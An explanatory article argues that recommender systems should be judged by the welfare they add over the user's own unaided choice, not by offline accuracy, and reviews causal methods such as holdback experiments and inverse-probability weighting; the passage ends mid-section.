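# Why an accurate recommendation is not always a good one: measuring recommendations by what they add to the user's own choice

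## What makes a recommendation accurate, and how is accuracy tested?

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a particular user. The items may be films, products, places to visit or other people's posts. Online shops adopted these systems on a large scale in the late 1990s, and streaming services, news sites and social networks now use them too. Researchers mostly judge a recommender by its accuracy, or how well it predicts which items a user will choose or rate highly.

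Another way to judge a recommendation is by the difference it makes to the user's welfare, compared with what they would have chosen without it. Welfare here means how well off the choice leaves them, after accounting for the money, time and effort they spent. A person who gets no recommendation still chooses something, and that choice may be just as good. This standard often agrees with accuracy, because people tend to choose things they like. But a highly accurate system can make no difference to anyone, and the usual test of accuracy is poorly suited to detecting this.

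### From past purchases to a ranked list

Many recommenders start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A filled cell records something the user did, such as buying the item or giving it four stars. Most cells are empty because no user tries more than a small fraction of a large catalogue. The software scores each empty cell in a user's row and lists the highest-scoring items.

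Here is an invented example from a grocery shop.

| | Bananas | Milk | Coffee | Lentils | Tahini | Dumplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | bought | bought | bought | | | bought |
| Omar | bought | bought | bought | bought | | |
| Ines | bought | | bought | bought | bought | |
| Paul | *hidden* | *hidden* | bought | bought | | |

Paul bought bananas and milk, but those two cells are hidden from the software. It can score the four remaining items for him using the purchases of people who shop as he does, an approach called collaborative filtering. In a crude version, each of the other shoppers gets one point for every visible purchase they share with Paul. Ruth shares only the coffee and gets one point. Omar and Ines share coffee and lentils and get two each. An item's score is the total points of the shoppers who bought it, so bananas score 5, milk 3, tahini 2 and dumplings 1. Paul's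 list ranks them in that order. Commercial systems use far more data and much more elaborate models, but they too typically produce a score for each item and a ranking.

### The offline test

To test accuracy, an evaluator takes a log of users' past choices, withholds some of them, runs the recommender on the rest and counts how many of the withheld choices appear in its lists. This is called offline evaluation because no live user takes part. Shani and Gunawardana's *Evaluating Recommendation Systems* describes several ways to decide which choices to withhold. The most realistic is to replay the log in chronological order and have the system predict each choice from the ones before it. Withholding everything after a certain date, or a few random items from each user regardless of date, takes less computation.

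A common score is precision at *k*, where *k* is the length of the list:

precision at *k* = (number of the top *k* items that are among the user's hidden choices) ÷ *k*

Paul's top three items are bananas, milk and tahini. Two of these are hidden purchases, so his precision at 3 is 2/3, or about 0.67. With a list of four, it falls to 2/4. The evaluator averages precision over all the test users. Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues (2004) point out in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* that precision is easy to understand, because 70% means that on average seven in every ten recommended items are relevant. Recall, a companion measure, is the share of hidden purchases that reach the list (for Paul, both of them). Where users give star ratings, evaluators often report the root mean squared error instead, which measures the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings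 and gives large misses more weight.

The test is cheap, and other researchers can repeat it on the same data. Shani and Gunawardana limit its role to ruling out poor algorithms before anyone pays for trials with real people.

### What the evaluator has to assume

Tahini counts as a mistake in Paul's list, but the log shows only that he did not buy any. He may dislike it, or he may never have heard of it, in which case it could be the most useful of the four suggestions. An evaluator who scores the list in the ordinary way has to treat the hidden choice as right and everything else as wrong. Even the hidden choice may not be right, since a purchase or a click is poor evidence that the person was glad of it afterwards. Some evaluators drop unrated items before scoring, but then they are no longer scoring the list that the user would get.

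Missing data can bias the standard scores as well as add noise. Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, used simulation to estimate the size of this distortion. In some cases, a plain list of popular items outscored a perfect personalised recommender. This happens because popular items are most likely to be in the log, and the scores count a good recommendation as a mistake if the user had not yet come across the item.

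The evaluator also has to assume that recommendations did not shape the recorded behaviour, or at least that people will behave the same way under the new system. Shani and Gunawardana note that an offline test therefore cannot directly measure a recommender's influence on what users do. Evidence suggests that recommenders influence even the ratings users give. Herlocker and colleagues describe a 2003 laboratory study in which people re-rated films while seeing a predicted rating that the experimenters had sometimes raised or lowered. The new ratings shifted slightly but measurably towards the prediction. A log from a site with a recommender partly reflects that recommender's influence, and Herlocker and colleagues found that few datasets recorded which recommendations users had been shown.

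Statisticians describe what is missing in terms of potential outcomes. For one user, one item and one occasion, Y(1) is what the user does if the recommendation appears and Y(0) is what the same user does if it does not, with 1 for taking the item and 0 for leaving it. The effect of the recommendation on the choice is Y(1) − Y(0). If Paul buys bananas every week whatever the shop suggests, both values are 1 and the effect is zero. If he would buy tahini only at the shop's suggestion, the values are 1 and 0 and the effect is 1. On any one occasion the shop either makes the suggestion or does not, so it observes only one of the two values, however much data it holds on Paul. Researchers can compare groups, for instance by giving some people in a news-reading study links to related stories and giving others none, but this yields the average difference between the groups, not the effect on any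 one reader.

The offline test score does not measure whether a recommendation would change what the customer would have chosen unaided. If the log comes from a shop that had no recommender, every hidden purchase is a case of Y(0) = 1, something the customer bought unprompted, so a system with a perfect score has picked out exactly the purchases that needed no recommendation. If the shop already had a recommender, the hidden purchases are a mixture of prompted and unprompted ones, usually with no label to tell them apart. The log is still useful, because what people buy unprompted is good evidence of their taste, and taste is a reasonable guide to what else they would like.

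### Bananas, and the early doubts

By 2004, new algorithms for predicting film ratings kept reaching about the same average error, 0.73 of a star on a five-star scale, and Herlocker and colleagues wondered whether any user would notice an improvement of 0.01. They also questioned how useful accurate predictions were, giving the example of a hypothetical grocery recommender that suggests bananas to every shopper who has not yet picked any up. The suggestion is highly accurate because almost everyone buys bananas, but it is useless because shoppers already know about them and the shop displays them where nobody can miss them. A shopper with none in the basket has most likely decided against them. Recommending the Beatles' *White Album* in a music shop is even worse, since most fans already own it.

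Herlocker and colleagues traced the problem to the test, which involves hiding past purchases one at a time and checking whether an algorithm can rediscover them. This favours the algorithms with the most obvious suggestions. They did not dismiss all obvious suggestions, though, and cite a 2001 study in which users liked to find some familiar items among their recommendations, apparently because these gave them confidence in the system. Users were also more willing to say they would buy the familiar items than the new ones.

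The same article distinguishes two properties that accuracy does not measure and that people often confuse. A recommendation is novel if the user was not aware of the item, and serendipitous if it leads the user to "a surprisingly interesting item he might not have otherwise discovered". Suppose a system recommends a film by the user's favourite director that the user had not heard of. The film is novel, but the recommendation is not serendipitous because the user would probably have found the film before long. A good film by a director new to the user is more likely to be serendipitous. The definition of serendipity in 2004 therefore already depended on what the user would have found alone, though the authors knew of no systematic attempt to measure it.

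They did pass on a rough remedy, which is to divide the probability that this user will like an item by the probability that an average user will, and rank items by the ratio. If Paul has a 90% chance of liking bananas and so does the average user, bananas get a ratio of 1. If he has a 30% chance of liking tahini and the average user has a 5% chance, tahini gets a 6 and ranks above bananas. But the ratio compares Paul with other people, not with what he would choose without the recommendation, so someone who already buys tahini every month would get an even higher ratio for it.

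John Riedl and Joseph Konstan, who had co-written the article, made the case more strongly two years later with Sean McNee. In *Being accurate is not enough* (2006), they argued that the field's narrow focus on accuracy had been misguided and even harmful, because the most accurate recommendations by the standard measures are sometimes not the most useful ones. They called their arguments informal, and the paper is best read as a statement of position. The position spread quickly, at least in what researchers wrote. *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) calls accuracy the most important measure of all, then a few lines later gives the example of a travel agency that accurately recommends places the customer has already visited. Introducing a 2012 workshop on evaluation, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues reported a general consensus that measuring error in predicting hidden ratings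 was far from enough to judge a recommender, though they noted that it was still by far the dominant offline method.

In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer (2020) criticise decisions based solely on quantities that are easy to measure, a fallacy named after the US defence secretary during the Vietnam War. They reviewed 117 papers on recommenders from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that over 92% relied on offline experiments alone. At the recommender field's own conference, the share was almost three in four. They also point out that a perfect prediction may be worth little to a shop if the customer would have bought the item anyway, and that the shop can lose a sale of something else it could have recommended in that space. This argument concerns the shop's revenue and applies only partly to the customer's welfare, because an extra purchase does not always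 leave the customer better off.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) object that researchers still typically score a model on finding the items that users somehow found in the past, when the aim should be to improve on what users found. Statistical corrections for the influence of an earlier recommender exist, they add, but these cannot properly evaluate a good item that the user never had the chance to see. Surveys of the literature support their criticism by showing that most studies use offline tests, which rely on past data. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) reviews studies of lists that match the mix of a user's past tastes. Of these studies, 88% used offline tests and only one ran an experiment on a live service. For the field as a whole, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of more than 70% for offline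 testing in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*.

*Point of Interest Recommendation* (2025), on systems that suggest places to visit, warns that focusing on accuracy favours famous sights, and that travellers who want to see those sights probably don't need a recommender to find them.

Companies can run a better test, the A/B test, in which they randomly assign live users to two versions of a system. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) treats A/B testing as a necessary part of applied work. But a test between two recommenders shows which one does better, not what either adds compared with no recommendation at all. Most academics have no live service to experiment on. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) expect offline tests to remain the main research method because commercial systems are proprietary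 and outsiders cannot verify the results that companies report.

*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) tests how well offline rankings reflect what people like. It ranks a large set of models twice, first with ordinary offline tests and then against much fuller records of preference. For films, the fuller record came from 51 MovieLens users, who said how interested they were in watching each of a pool of recommended titles. For short videos, it came from 1,411 users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou, with viewing data for nearly all of 3,327 videos. The paper measures agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

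For films, the target the authors consider most practical is ten titles that the user is very interested in. On that target, the best ordinary test reached a tau of 0.29, meaning that it agreed with the fuller record on roughly 65 of every 100 pairs of models. That test ranked the fuller record's top model 40th. On the videos, every version of the ordinary test gave a negative tau, as low as −0.59, or agreement on about 20 pairs in 100. The authors did not isolate the cause, but they suspect, among other things, that watching time is a poor substitute for ratings and that the video data lack a usable order in time. The fuller records also correct only the first of the evaluator's two assumptions. They show what people want, or will watch, once an item is in front of them, but not whether they would have found it without help.

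## What is a recommendation worth if the user would have chosen the same thing anyway?

A recommender can be perfectly accurate and still leave users no better off if it only recommends what they were about to choose. Castells and Jannach (2023), in their primer *Recommender Systems*, give the example of a customer on a video rental site who liked the first two *Avengers* films and rated them highly. An algorithm recommends three more *Avengers* films and some related superhero films. Its accuracy might reach 100%, they write, but the list is obvious and perhaps monotonous for the customer, and the site gains little because the customer would have rented those films anyway.

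The reasoning behind this judgement has four steps:

1. A recommendation is an act, because it puts one item in front of somebody instead of another.
2. An act is worth as much to a person as the difference it makes to their welfare.
3. For a recommendation, this means the difference from how well off their unaided choice would have left them.
4. Accuracy does not measure this difference.

If all four steps hold, a high accuracy score is not enough to show that a recommendation did the user any good.

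### Why compare with the unaided choice?

Weather forecasters do not change the weather, so it makes sense to judge them on whether they were right. *Recommendations as treatments* (Joachims, London and colleagues, 2021) says a recommender has more in common with a doctor choosing a treatment, since both intervene to bring about a good outcome. The paper calls recommendation "primarily about acting—not prediction". Even displaying a predicted star rating is an intervention, because it shifts the ratings people give.

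Valuing an act by the difference it makes is common in medicine and economics, and philosophers call the idea the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson (2018), which criticises the account, formulates it as the claim that an action benefits a person overall if and only if they would have been worse off without it. A well-known difficulty for the account is preemption. Suppose a streaming service suggests a film at eight o'clock, and a friend was going to suggest the same film at five past. The service's suggestion made almost no difference, yet it seems odd to say that it did the user no good. This is a real problem for deciding who deserves credit, but it matters less to a service deciding what to show. If the user is about to hear of the film anyway, the service has a good reason to show something else.

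Measuring a recommendation's value from zero would credit the recommender with all the enjoyment a user gets from a film, even if they had already planned to watch it. Measuring from the best item in the catalogue shows how much better the recommendation could have been, but the result is never above zero, so it does not separate helpful suggestions from harmful ones. Measuring from the user's unaided choice avoids both problems, although people disagree about what counts as unaided on a site that always shows its items in some order.

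Measuring accuracy involves no such comparison. A recommender that scores films by how well they suit a user's tastes will typically give a film the same score for two people who would enjoy it equally, even if one already plans to watch it tonight and the other has never heard of it.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) uses a theoretical model to show how a recommender's benefit can change while the recommender stays equally good. Users in the model learn about items partly by consuming similar ones, and a parameter, ρ, sets how closely the values of similar items are related. Users with recommendations end up equally well off at any ρ, but users without them do better as ρ rises, because their own experience teaches them more. The recommender's benefit therefore shrinks as ρ rises.

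### The gain as a formula

Let c₁ be the user's choice with the recommendation and c₀ their unaided choice. Let u be how well off a choice leaves them before counting the effort of searching and deciding, and let s be that effort, in the same units. The marginal welfare gain, or "the gain" for short, is

G = E[u(c₁) − s₁] − E[u(c₀) − s₀]

E is the average over everything uncertain, such as the user's mood that day. The second half of the formula describes the baseline, which is the situation without the recommendation. If G is positive, the recommendation leaves the user better off on average.

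The same quantity splits into two parts:

G = P(c₁ ≠ c₀) × E[u(c₁) − u(c₀) | c₁ ≠ c₀] + E[s₀ − s₁]

The gain is the probability that the recommendation changes the choice, times the average improvement when it does, plus the effort saved. When the choice stays the same, u(c₁) and u(c₀) are equal, so any gain comes only from the effort saved.

Suppose a system predicts every unaided choice perfectly and recommends exactly those items. As long as nobody rejects an item just because a machine suggested it, c₁ always equals c₀, so the first part is zero and G = E[s₀ − s₁]. The system can only save people effort, because it doesn't change what they choose.

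Netflix's "continue watching" row comes close to this. It lists films and series the user has started, which are often what they came back for, and it saves them a search. In their study of Netflix, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) do not count the row as a recommendation.

The conclusion depends on which choices the system predicts. A system that could predict what each user would choose if they knew the whole catalogue would be extremely useful. But past choices are a poor guide to that, because users made them knowing only part of the catalogue.

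Decision theorists value information in much the same way, as the expected utility of deciding with it minus the expected utility of deciding without it. Free information cannot make an ideally rational person worse off on average, since they can always ignore it. Recommendations can make real users worse off on average, because users sometimes accept a suggestion that is worse for them than what they would have picked.

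### One evening, three suggestions

Suppose a user is choosing a film for the evening, and we rate their welfare at the end of it on a scale from 0 to 10. Without a recommendation, they choose film A, worth 8 to them, with probability 0.9, and otherwise settle for something worth 5. Their average welfare is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. The service can make one suggestion, and for now we assume that the user spends the same effort searching whatever the service does.

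The recommender could suggest film A, which raises the probability that the user watches it to 0.95. It could suggest film B, which the user has never heard of but which would be worth 9 to them, and they accept it half the time. Or it could suggest clip C, which looks tempting but is worth only 6, and they accept it 80% of the time. If they turn down B or C, they choose as they would have without a recommendation.

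| Suggestion | Probability of taking it unaided | Probability of taking it when recommended | Uplift | Average welfare | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7.85 | +0.15 |
| Film B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8.35 | +0.65 |
| Clip C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6.34 | −1.36 |

Uplift is how much a recommendation changes the probability that the user takes the item, whether or not the item is good for them.

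The split formula gives the same gains. Suggesting A changes the choice on 5% of evenings, from something worth 5 to something worth 8, for a gain of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Suggesting B changes the choice on half of evenings, from an average of 7.7 to 9, for a gain of 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65. Suggesting C changes the choice on 80% of evenings, from an average of 7.7 to 6, for a gain of 0.8 × (−1.7) = −1.36.

Ranking items by how likely the user is to take them gives the order A, C, B. Ranking by uplift gives C, B, A, and ranking by the gain gives B, A, C. The first two methods both put C above B, although suggesting C leaves the user worse off than suggesting nothing. If the service had a log from before it had a recommender, an offline test on that log would count A as a correct suggestion, but never B or C.

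Correcting accuracy for how much the user enjoys each item is not enough, because the calculation treats a refusal as an evening worth nothing. Multiplying the probability of acceptance by the item's worth gives 7.6 for A, 4.5 for B and 4.8 for C, so the order is still A, C, B. But a user who turns down B has their usual evening, worth 7.7 on average, so the service risks very little by suggesting it.

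Once the calculation includes what happens after a refusal, it ranks the suggestions correctly even without subtracting the baseline, because taking 7.7 away from 7.85, 8.35 and 6.34 does not change their order. The baseline is still needed to see that C is worse than no suggestion and to compare users. Suppose a second user would have found B unaided. Recommending B leaves this user with 9, more than the first user's average of 8.35, but the gain is zero. If the service can suggest B to only one of them, it should choose the first user.

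The baseline also limits how much suggesting A can add. Even if the suggestion made the user certain to watch A, the gain would be only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, because they already watch it on nine evenings out of ten.

### Adding to what the shopper knows

*Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (Heymann, Vasile and Rohde, 2022) defines the value of a recommender in almost the same terms, as the difference in utility between the user's decisions with and without the recommendation. Its model describes someone shopping for a single item, such as a phone. The products the shopper knows about are called the awareness set, and a recommendation adds a product to that set. A product's utility is the most the shopper would pay for it minus its price. The shopper buys whichever known product has the highest utility, or buys nothing, which has a utility of 0.

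Suppose a shopper knows of two phones. They would pay up to €400 for the first, which costs €350, and up to €500 for the second, which costs €480. Their utility, the most they would pay minus the price, is €50 for the first and €20 for the second, so they buy the first. If the shop then tells them about a third phone that costs €520 and for which they would pay up to €600, they buy that one instead. Their utility rises from €50 to €80, so the recommendation is worth €30. Recommending the first phone would have been worth nothing, because they would have bought it anyway. Recommending a luxury phone that costs €890 and for which they would pay up to €900 would also have been worth nothing. They value it more than the others, but its utility is only €10, so they would not buy it.

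In this model, a recommendation is worth the utility of the new product minus the utility of the shopper's best existing option, or zero if that difference is negative. Bestsellers score low on this measure. Heymann and colleagues suggest estimating the awareness set from the shopper's browsing history and previous purchases, and adding the category's most popular products because they assume shoppers already know about them.

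Heymann and colleagues tested their approach on simulated shoppers, because real sales data do not show the most that a person would have paid. Their test departs from the definition by scoring each list on its best option, including buying nothing, as though the shopper knew of no other products. The score therefore ignores what the shopper would have chosen unaided. The rule for choosing products ignores this too, because it multiplies the probability that the shopper would prefer the product to nothing by the value of the sale. It could well select the luxury phone, even though this shopper would ignore it and buy the first one.

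The "welfare" in the paper's title is also broader than the user's. It is the shopper's utility plus the seller's revenue, and because the price cancels out, the sum equals the most the shopper would pay. Maximising this total can leave shoppers worse off. One simulation had 1,000 shoppers, 100 products and a recommender with perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes. Changing the recommender's goal from shoppers' utility to combined welfare raised combined welfare by about 5%, from 20.58 to 21.51, but reduced shoppers' average utility by about a fifth, from 14.32 to 11.31.

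Recommendations never harm shoppers in this model, because shoppers can ignore anything they do not want, so the model has no equivalent of clip C. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) models Netflix viewing, and in its model a recommendation can harm the user. Each title has a true utility for the user, but when deciding what to watch, the user adds a bonus to the recommended one. Suppose the user's favourite is worth 8, the recommended title is worth 6 and the bonus is 3. The user compares 9 with 8 and watches the recommended title, which is 2 points worse.

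Whether this user has lost out depends on what the bonus represents. Aridor and colleagues use it to represent how recommendations make titles easier to find. The user is 1 point better off overall if all 3 points are effort saved, but 2 points worse off if the bonus reflects only a prominent picture attracting attention. The viewing records would be the same in both cases. For this reason, Zielnicki and colleagues, whose model has a similar bonus, avoid making precise claims about how much recommendations are worth to users.

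Aridor and colleagues also distinguish between people who switch from one title to another and people who watch something instead of nothing. This distinction shows why the average quality of what people watch is a poor measure of how much they gain from recommendations. If better recommendations move one user from a title worth 5 to one worth 6, and another from watching nothing, worth 0, to a title worth 3, both users are better off, but the average worth of the titles watched falls from 5 to 4.5.

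### Saved effort, reassurance and trust

People often like predictable recommendations for good reasons, including convenience. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) lists reducing the effort of searching for a suitable item among the ways that recommenders influence users. Castells and Jannach say that recommending "Yesterday" to a Beatles fan adds little, because the fan knows the song and can search for it at any time. But they acknowledge that it may still be a welcome choice in an automatic playlist on a long drive.

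The formula already allows for this, and the effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that suggesting film A also saves the user effort worth 0.7, because A appears at the top of the screen and they press play. The gain from A is then 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85, which is more than the 0.65 from film B if B saves no effort on balance, perhaps because the user has to read about an unfamiliar film and watch the trailer before deciding. A ranks higher whenever the effort it saves exceeds the effort B saves by more than 0.5. If each suggestion saved the same amount of searching when accepted and none otherwise, that saving would have to be worth more than about 1.1 points for A to rank higher, since the user also accepts B half the time.

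Predictable suggestions are most useful when searching takes much of the user's effort. For someone who reorders the same groceries every week, typing out the list may be the only real difficulty, and a shop that fills the basket correctly has done nearly all that a recommender could do. Such suggestions are less useful to someone choosing a film for the evening who would have found the suggested film in ten seconds.

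Good recommendations don't always reduce effort, either. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* analyses a large randomised experiment at an online retailer that replaced a bestseller ranking with personalised ones. Shoppers who saw the personalised rankings searched more and bought more. Under the paper's model of shopper behaviour, consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, rose substantially. Presumably people kept looking because they were seeing more products that interested them. A service that judged its recommendations only by how quickly people stopped searching would have counted the personalised rankings as a failure.

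Reassurance is harder to fit into the split. Someone who was going to watch A anyway may enjoy it more, or worry less about missing something better, because the service suggested it too. The original formula can cover this if u includes the feeling, but the split needs an extra term for the value the recommendation adds on evenings when the choice stays the same. For reassurance alone to lift A above B in the example, it would have to add more than half a point to each evening with A. That seems a lot for a film the user already chooses nine times out of ten, though it may be realistic for a stressful choice, such as a honeymoon hotel.

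Recommending something the user would have chosen anyway may still build trust, which affects later choices. Konstan and Terveen, in *Human-centered recommender systems* (2021), allow that even bananas may be a useful suggestion early on, if they convince a new user that the system "understands" them. Suppose that showing A on the first evening makes the user more willing to try unfamiliar films, so that they accept suggestions like B 60% of the time instead of 50%. Each later suggestion like B then gains an extra 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13. Showing A first gives up 0.5, the difference between the gains from B and A, which the service recovers after four more evenings.

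But trust also makes people more likely to accept bad suggestions. If the same user's acceptance of clips like C rises from 80% to 90%, each such suggestion leaves them a further 0.17 worse off. So the trust that familiar suggestions build is only as valuable to the user as the service's later recommendations. And once the user trusts the service, building trust is no longer a reason to keep suggesting A.

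### What a wasted slot costs

Suggesting an item that the user would have found anyway takes a place that another suggestion could have filled. In the film example, with one slot and no difference in effort, the user ends up 0.5 points worse off whenever the service shows A instead of B. Space is scarce even on a large screen. Zielnicki and colleagues report that most users engage with Netflix's recommendations in the first five places of the first five rows, which is 25 places for a US catalogue of about 7,000 titles.

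*Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Spotify. Some listeners follow an artist and check for new releases every week. They are always-takers, people who would take the item with or without the recommendation. Their behaviour is also the easiest to predict, so a model trained to predict what people will play tends to give them its recommendation slots, leaving fewer for listeners who would not have found the release on their own.

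A two-week test on millions of users compared a recommendation model with the same model plus a rule that withholds a recommendation when the listener is likely to play the item anyway. The rule reduced the number of recommendations shown per user by 7.1%. Time spent on recommended content fell by 0.37%, a change too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −0.86% to +0.21%). At least some of the withheld recommendations would therefore have added very little to that time.

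The experiment does not establish that the other 93% of recommendations made a difference, although Vlontzos and colleagues infer that they did. They chose the rule's cut-offs to reach a target reduction in recommendations without losing much listening, so the 7% partly reflects that target. A stricter cut-off might have removed more recommendations with little loss of listening. The result also concerns minutes of listening, and the paper does not report how much listeners would have gained from something better in the freed slots.

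That gain depends on what else the service can offer. If it has nothing better than film A, showing A does the user no harm and may save them a little time. If the only alternative is clip C, showing A is clearly right. If C is the only candidate, the best option is abstention, which means recommending nothing and leaving the user to their usual 7.7.

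## How can anyone find out what the user would have done without the recommendation?

In the film example, we assumed we knew how the user's evening would go without a recommendation. A real service has to estimate this, and the most readily available number, a count of clicks on its recommendations, is a poor guide. The University of Florida's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?* (2018) cites a report by the consultancy McKinsey that attributed 35% of Amazon's sales to recommendations. Anuj Kumar, a business professor at the university, found such estimates "hard to believe" and ran an experiment to check them.

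### Gloves and hats

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of shoppers who go to Amazon for winter gloves, notice a hat recommended on the same page and click on it. Counting clicks credits the recommender with all these visits to the hat's page. But people who want gloves often want a hat too, and some of these shoppers would have searched for one a few minutes later without the recommendation. This is called correlated demand, meaning that people interested in one product tend to be interested in the other, whether or not the shop links them.

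Correlated demand is normal because recommenders select for it. A list headed "Customers who bought this also bought" consists of products that people already tend to buy together. Kumar makes the same point and adds that shoppers can easily find most of these products without the list, using the shop's menus and search box.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish causal clicks, which take shoppers to pages they would not otherwise have reached, from convenience clicks, which at most save them some effort in reaching pages they would have reached anyway. The two kinds look identical in the shop's records. Simply counting every click as causal has produced estimates that recommenders generate roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity and revenue.

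Watching what happens after a shop introduces recommendations does not show what customers would have done without them either. Sharma and colleagues describe a study of a Swiss online grocer that introduced a recommender in May 2006. Clicks on recommendations and the revenue from them grew over the next two years, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of that revenue the shop would have earned anyway.

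### Withholding recommendations at random

The most direct way to find the baseline is to hide the recommendations from some people and see what they do. This is an A/B test in which one version of the site has no recommendations, and the people who get that version are called the holdback. Because only chance separates the groups, they contain about the same proportion of people who want hats. Those in the holdback who want one badly enough go and find it, and their visits become part of the baseline. The average effect of the recommendations is then a subtraction:

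average effect = (average outcome with recommendations) − (average outcome in the holdback)

The outcome can be anything the service records, such as pages viewed, purchases or minutes watched.

The clearest trial that Sharma and colleagues review is one by Belluf, Xavier and Giglio, who randomly assigned 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site to receive recommendations or none for a month in 2012. Recommendations raised the number of pages each user viewed by 5% to 9%. In another trial, 155,000 customers of a mobile games shop saw either personalised or non-personalised recommendations. No group went without recommendations, so the researchers could only compare sales with an earlier period that had none. They estimated that personalised recommendations might have raised sales by up to 3.6%.

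Kumar and Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School ran their experiment on the website of a US department store with annual revenue of over $400 million. *Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand* (Kumar and Hosanagar, 2018) analyses 869,764 visits over nine weeks in 2015. In about half of them, the page for a product such as a women's top also showed four similar tops. In the other half, the holdback, the software still picked four products for each page, but the page did not show them, so the researchers could count how often people found those products by themselves.

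They found them often. For every 1,000 product pages that visitors opened, they went on to view a recommended product about 267 times when the page displayed it and 176 times when it did not, or two-thirds as often. The share was higher for purchases. Per page opened, visitors later spent an average of 56.5 cents on the recommended products when they could see them and 48.2 cents when they could not, which is 85% as much. (Per visit, the share is nearer 75%, because people who saw recommendations opened more pages.)

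Some of the extra spending also replaced spending on other products. Average spending on the product whose page the visitor had opened fell from $1.83 to $1.67, apparently because some shoppers switched to one of the alternatives. Counting clicks would have recorded each switch as a new sale.

The size of the effect on sales is less certain than its direction. The 2018 draft estimates, after statistical adjustment, that displaying the alternatives reduced sales of the original product by 1.9% and raised sales of the recommended ones by 9%. Wan, Kumar and Li's *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* quotes a fall of 8.5% and a rise of 24.5% from the version published in 2019. The 11% overall gain reported in the draft is for the combined sales of a product and its recommended alternatives, not the store's total sales.

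Wan and colleagues analysed the same trial from closer to the shopper's point of view. They followed each visitor's search within one category, such as skirts, until the visitor bought something or the data ended. With recommendations, 6.1% of searches led to a purchase, compared with 6.0% without. Without recommendations, visitors made more use of the store's other tools, opening more category pages (1.99 per search, against 1.90) and slightly more pages of search results.

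### Was it the suggestion, or just seeing the title?

A holdback shows how much recommendations change behaviour, but not why. A recommendation might work by bringing an item to the user's attention (exposure) or by indicating that the item is likely to suit them (information). In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated the two on MovieLens, a free, non-commercial site where people rate films and get recommendations.

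The researchers randomly assigned films, separately for each user, rather than assigning users to groups. They took the 750 films that the site expected the user to like most among those the user had not yet rated, and sorted them into sets of three with nearly equal predicted ratings. Within each set, they chose one film at random that could appear both among the eight "top picks" on the user's home page and in a survey. Another could appear only in the survey, which showed its title and poster and asked what rating the user expected to give it, without revealing the site's prediction. They kept the third out of both, as a control. Since both recommended and survey-only films could appear in the survey, the difference between them is the effect of the recommendation beyond exposure.

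The trial ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. Among the sets of films that the survey or the home page used, people watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation raised it by another 1.8, to 3.2%. On these figures, people would have watched about three in eight of the recommended films they watched even without exposure or recommendation (1.2 ÷ 3.2).

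The relative effects of exposure and information depend on what counts as a viewing. The site does not show films, so the researchers relied on users' reports. The figures above use their stricter measure, which requires some evidence that the user saw the film during the trial. When they counted every film that a user rated, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3. The survey may have prompted people to rate films they had seen long before, which would inflate the exposure effect on this looser measure. A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), again concludes that information has the stronger influence, particularly for less experienced users.

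MovieLens users are unusual, and the users in this trial were even more so, because they had all rated more than 100 films and only about a third of the people invited enrolled. Each person also had films in all three conditions, so time spent watching a recommended film was no longer available for a control film. If recommended films often displaced control films in this way, people would have watched more than 1.2% of these films with no recommendations at all. Withholding recommendations entirely from a separate group of users would avoid this problem. The comparison also cannot show whether anyone watched more films in total.

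### Reusing old records

A trial has to withhold the recommendation from some users. Joachims and colleagues point out that a live test usually has to run for days or weeks, and that people in the worse group have a worse experience throughout. A service that already makes some of its everyday decisions at random can use the records of those decisions instead, as long as it corrects for how likely each decision was.

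Suppose a music service has 1,000 fans of an artist and 1,000 newcomers. It withholds a recommendation for the artist's new album from a random 10% of the fans and 50% of the newcomers. Without it, 80 of the 100 fans and 50 of the 500 newcomers play the album anyway. That is 130 of 600 people, or 22%, which understates the baseline because newcomers are most of the 600 but only half of all users. The correction divides each person's outcome by the probability that the service withheld the recommendation from them, so each of the 100 fans counts as 10 people and each of the 500 newcomers as 2. That gives (80 × 10 + 50 × 2) ÷ 2,000, or 45%, which is the right baseline for the whole group.

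If the service always made the recommendation to fans, its records contain nothing about what fans do without it, and no weighting can fill that gap. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. If the service withholds the recommendation from one fan in a thousand, each of those fans has to stand for a thousand people, so a few unusual cases can change the estimate a lot.

### A sudden crowd at one product page

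Researchers outside a shop cannot run a trial that hides its recommendations, but they can look for natural experiments, which here are unplanned events that change how many people see a recommendation. One candidate is a sudden surge of visitors to a single product. The extra visitors see the recommendations on that product's page, and researchers can count how many click on them.

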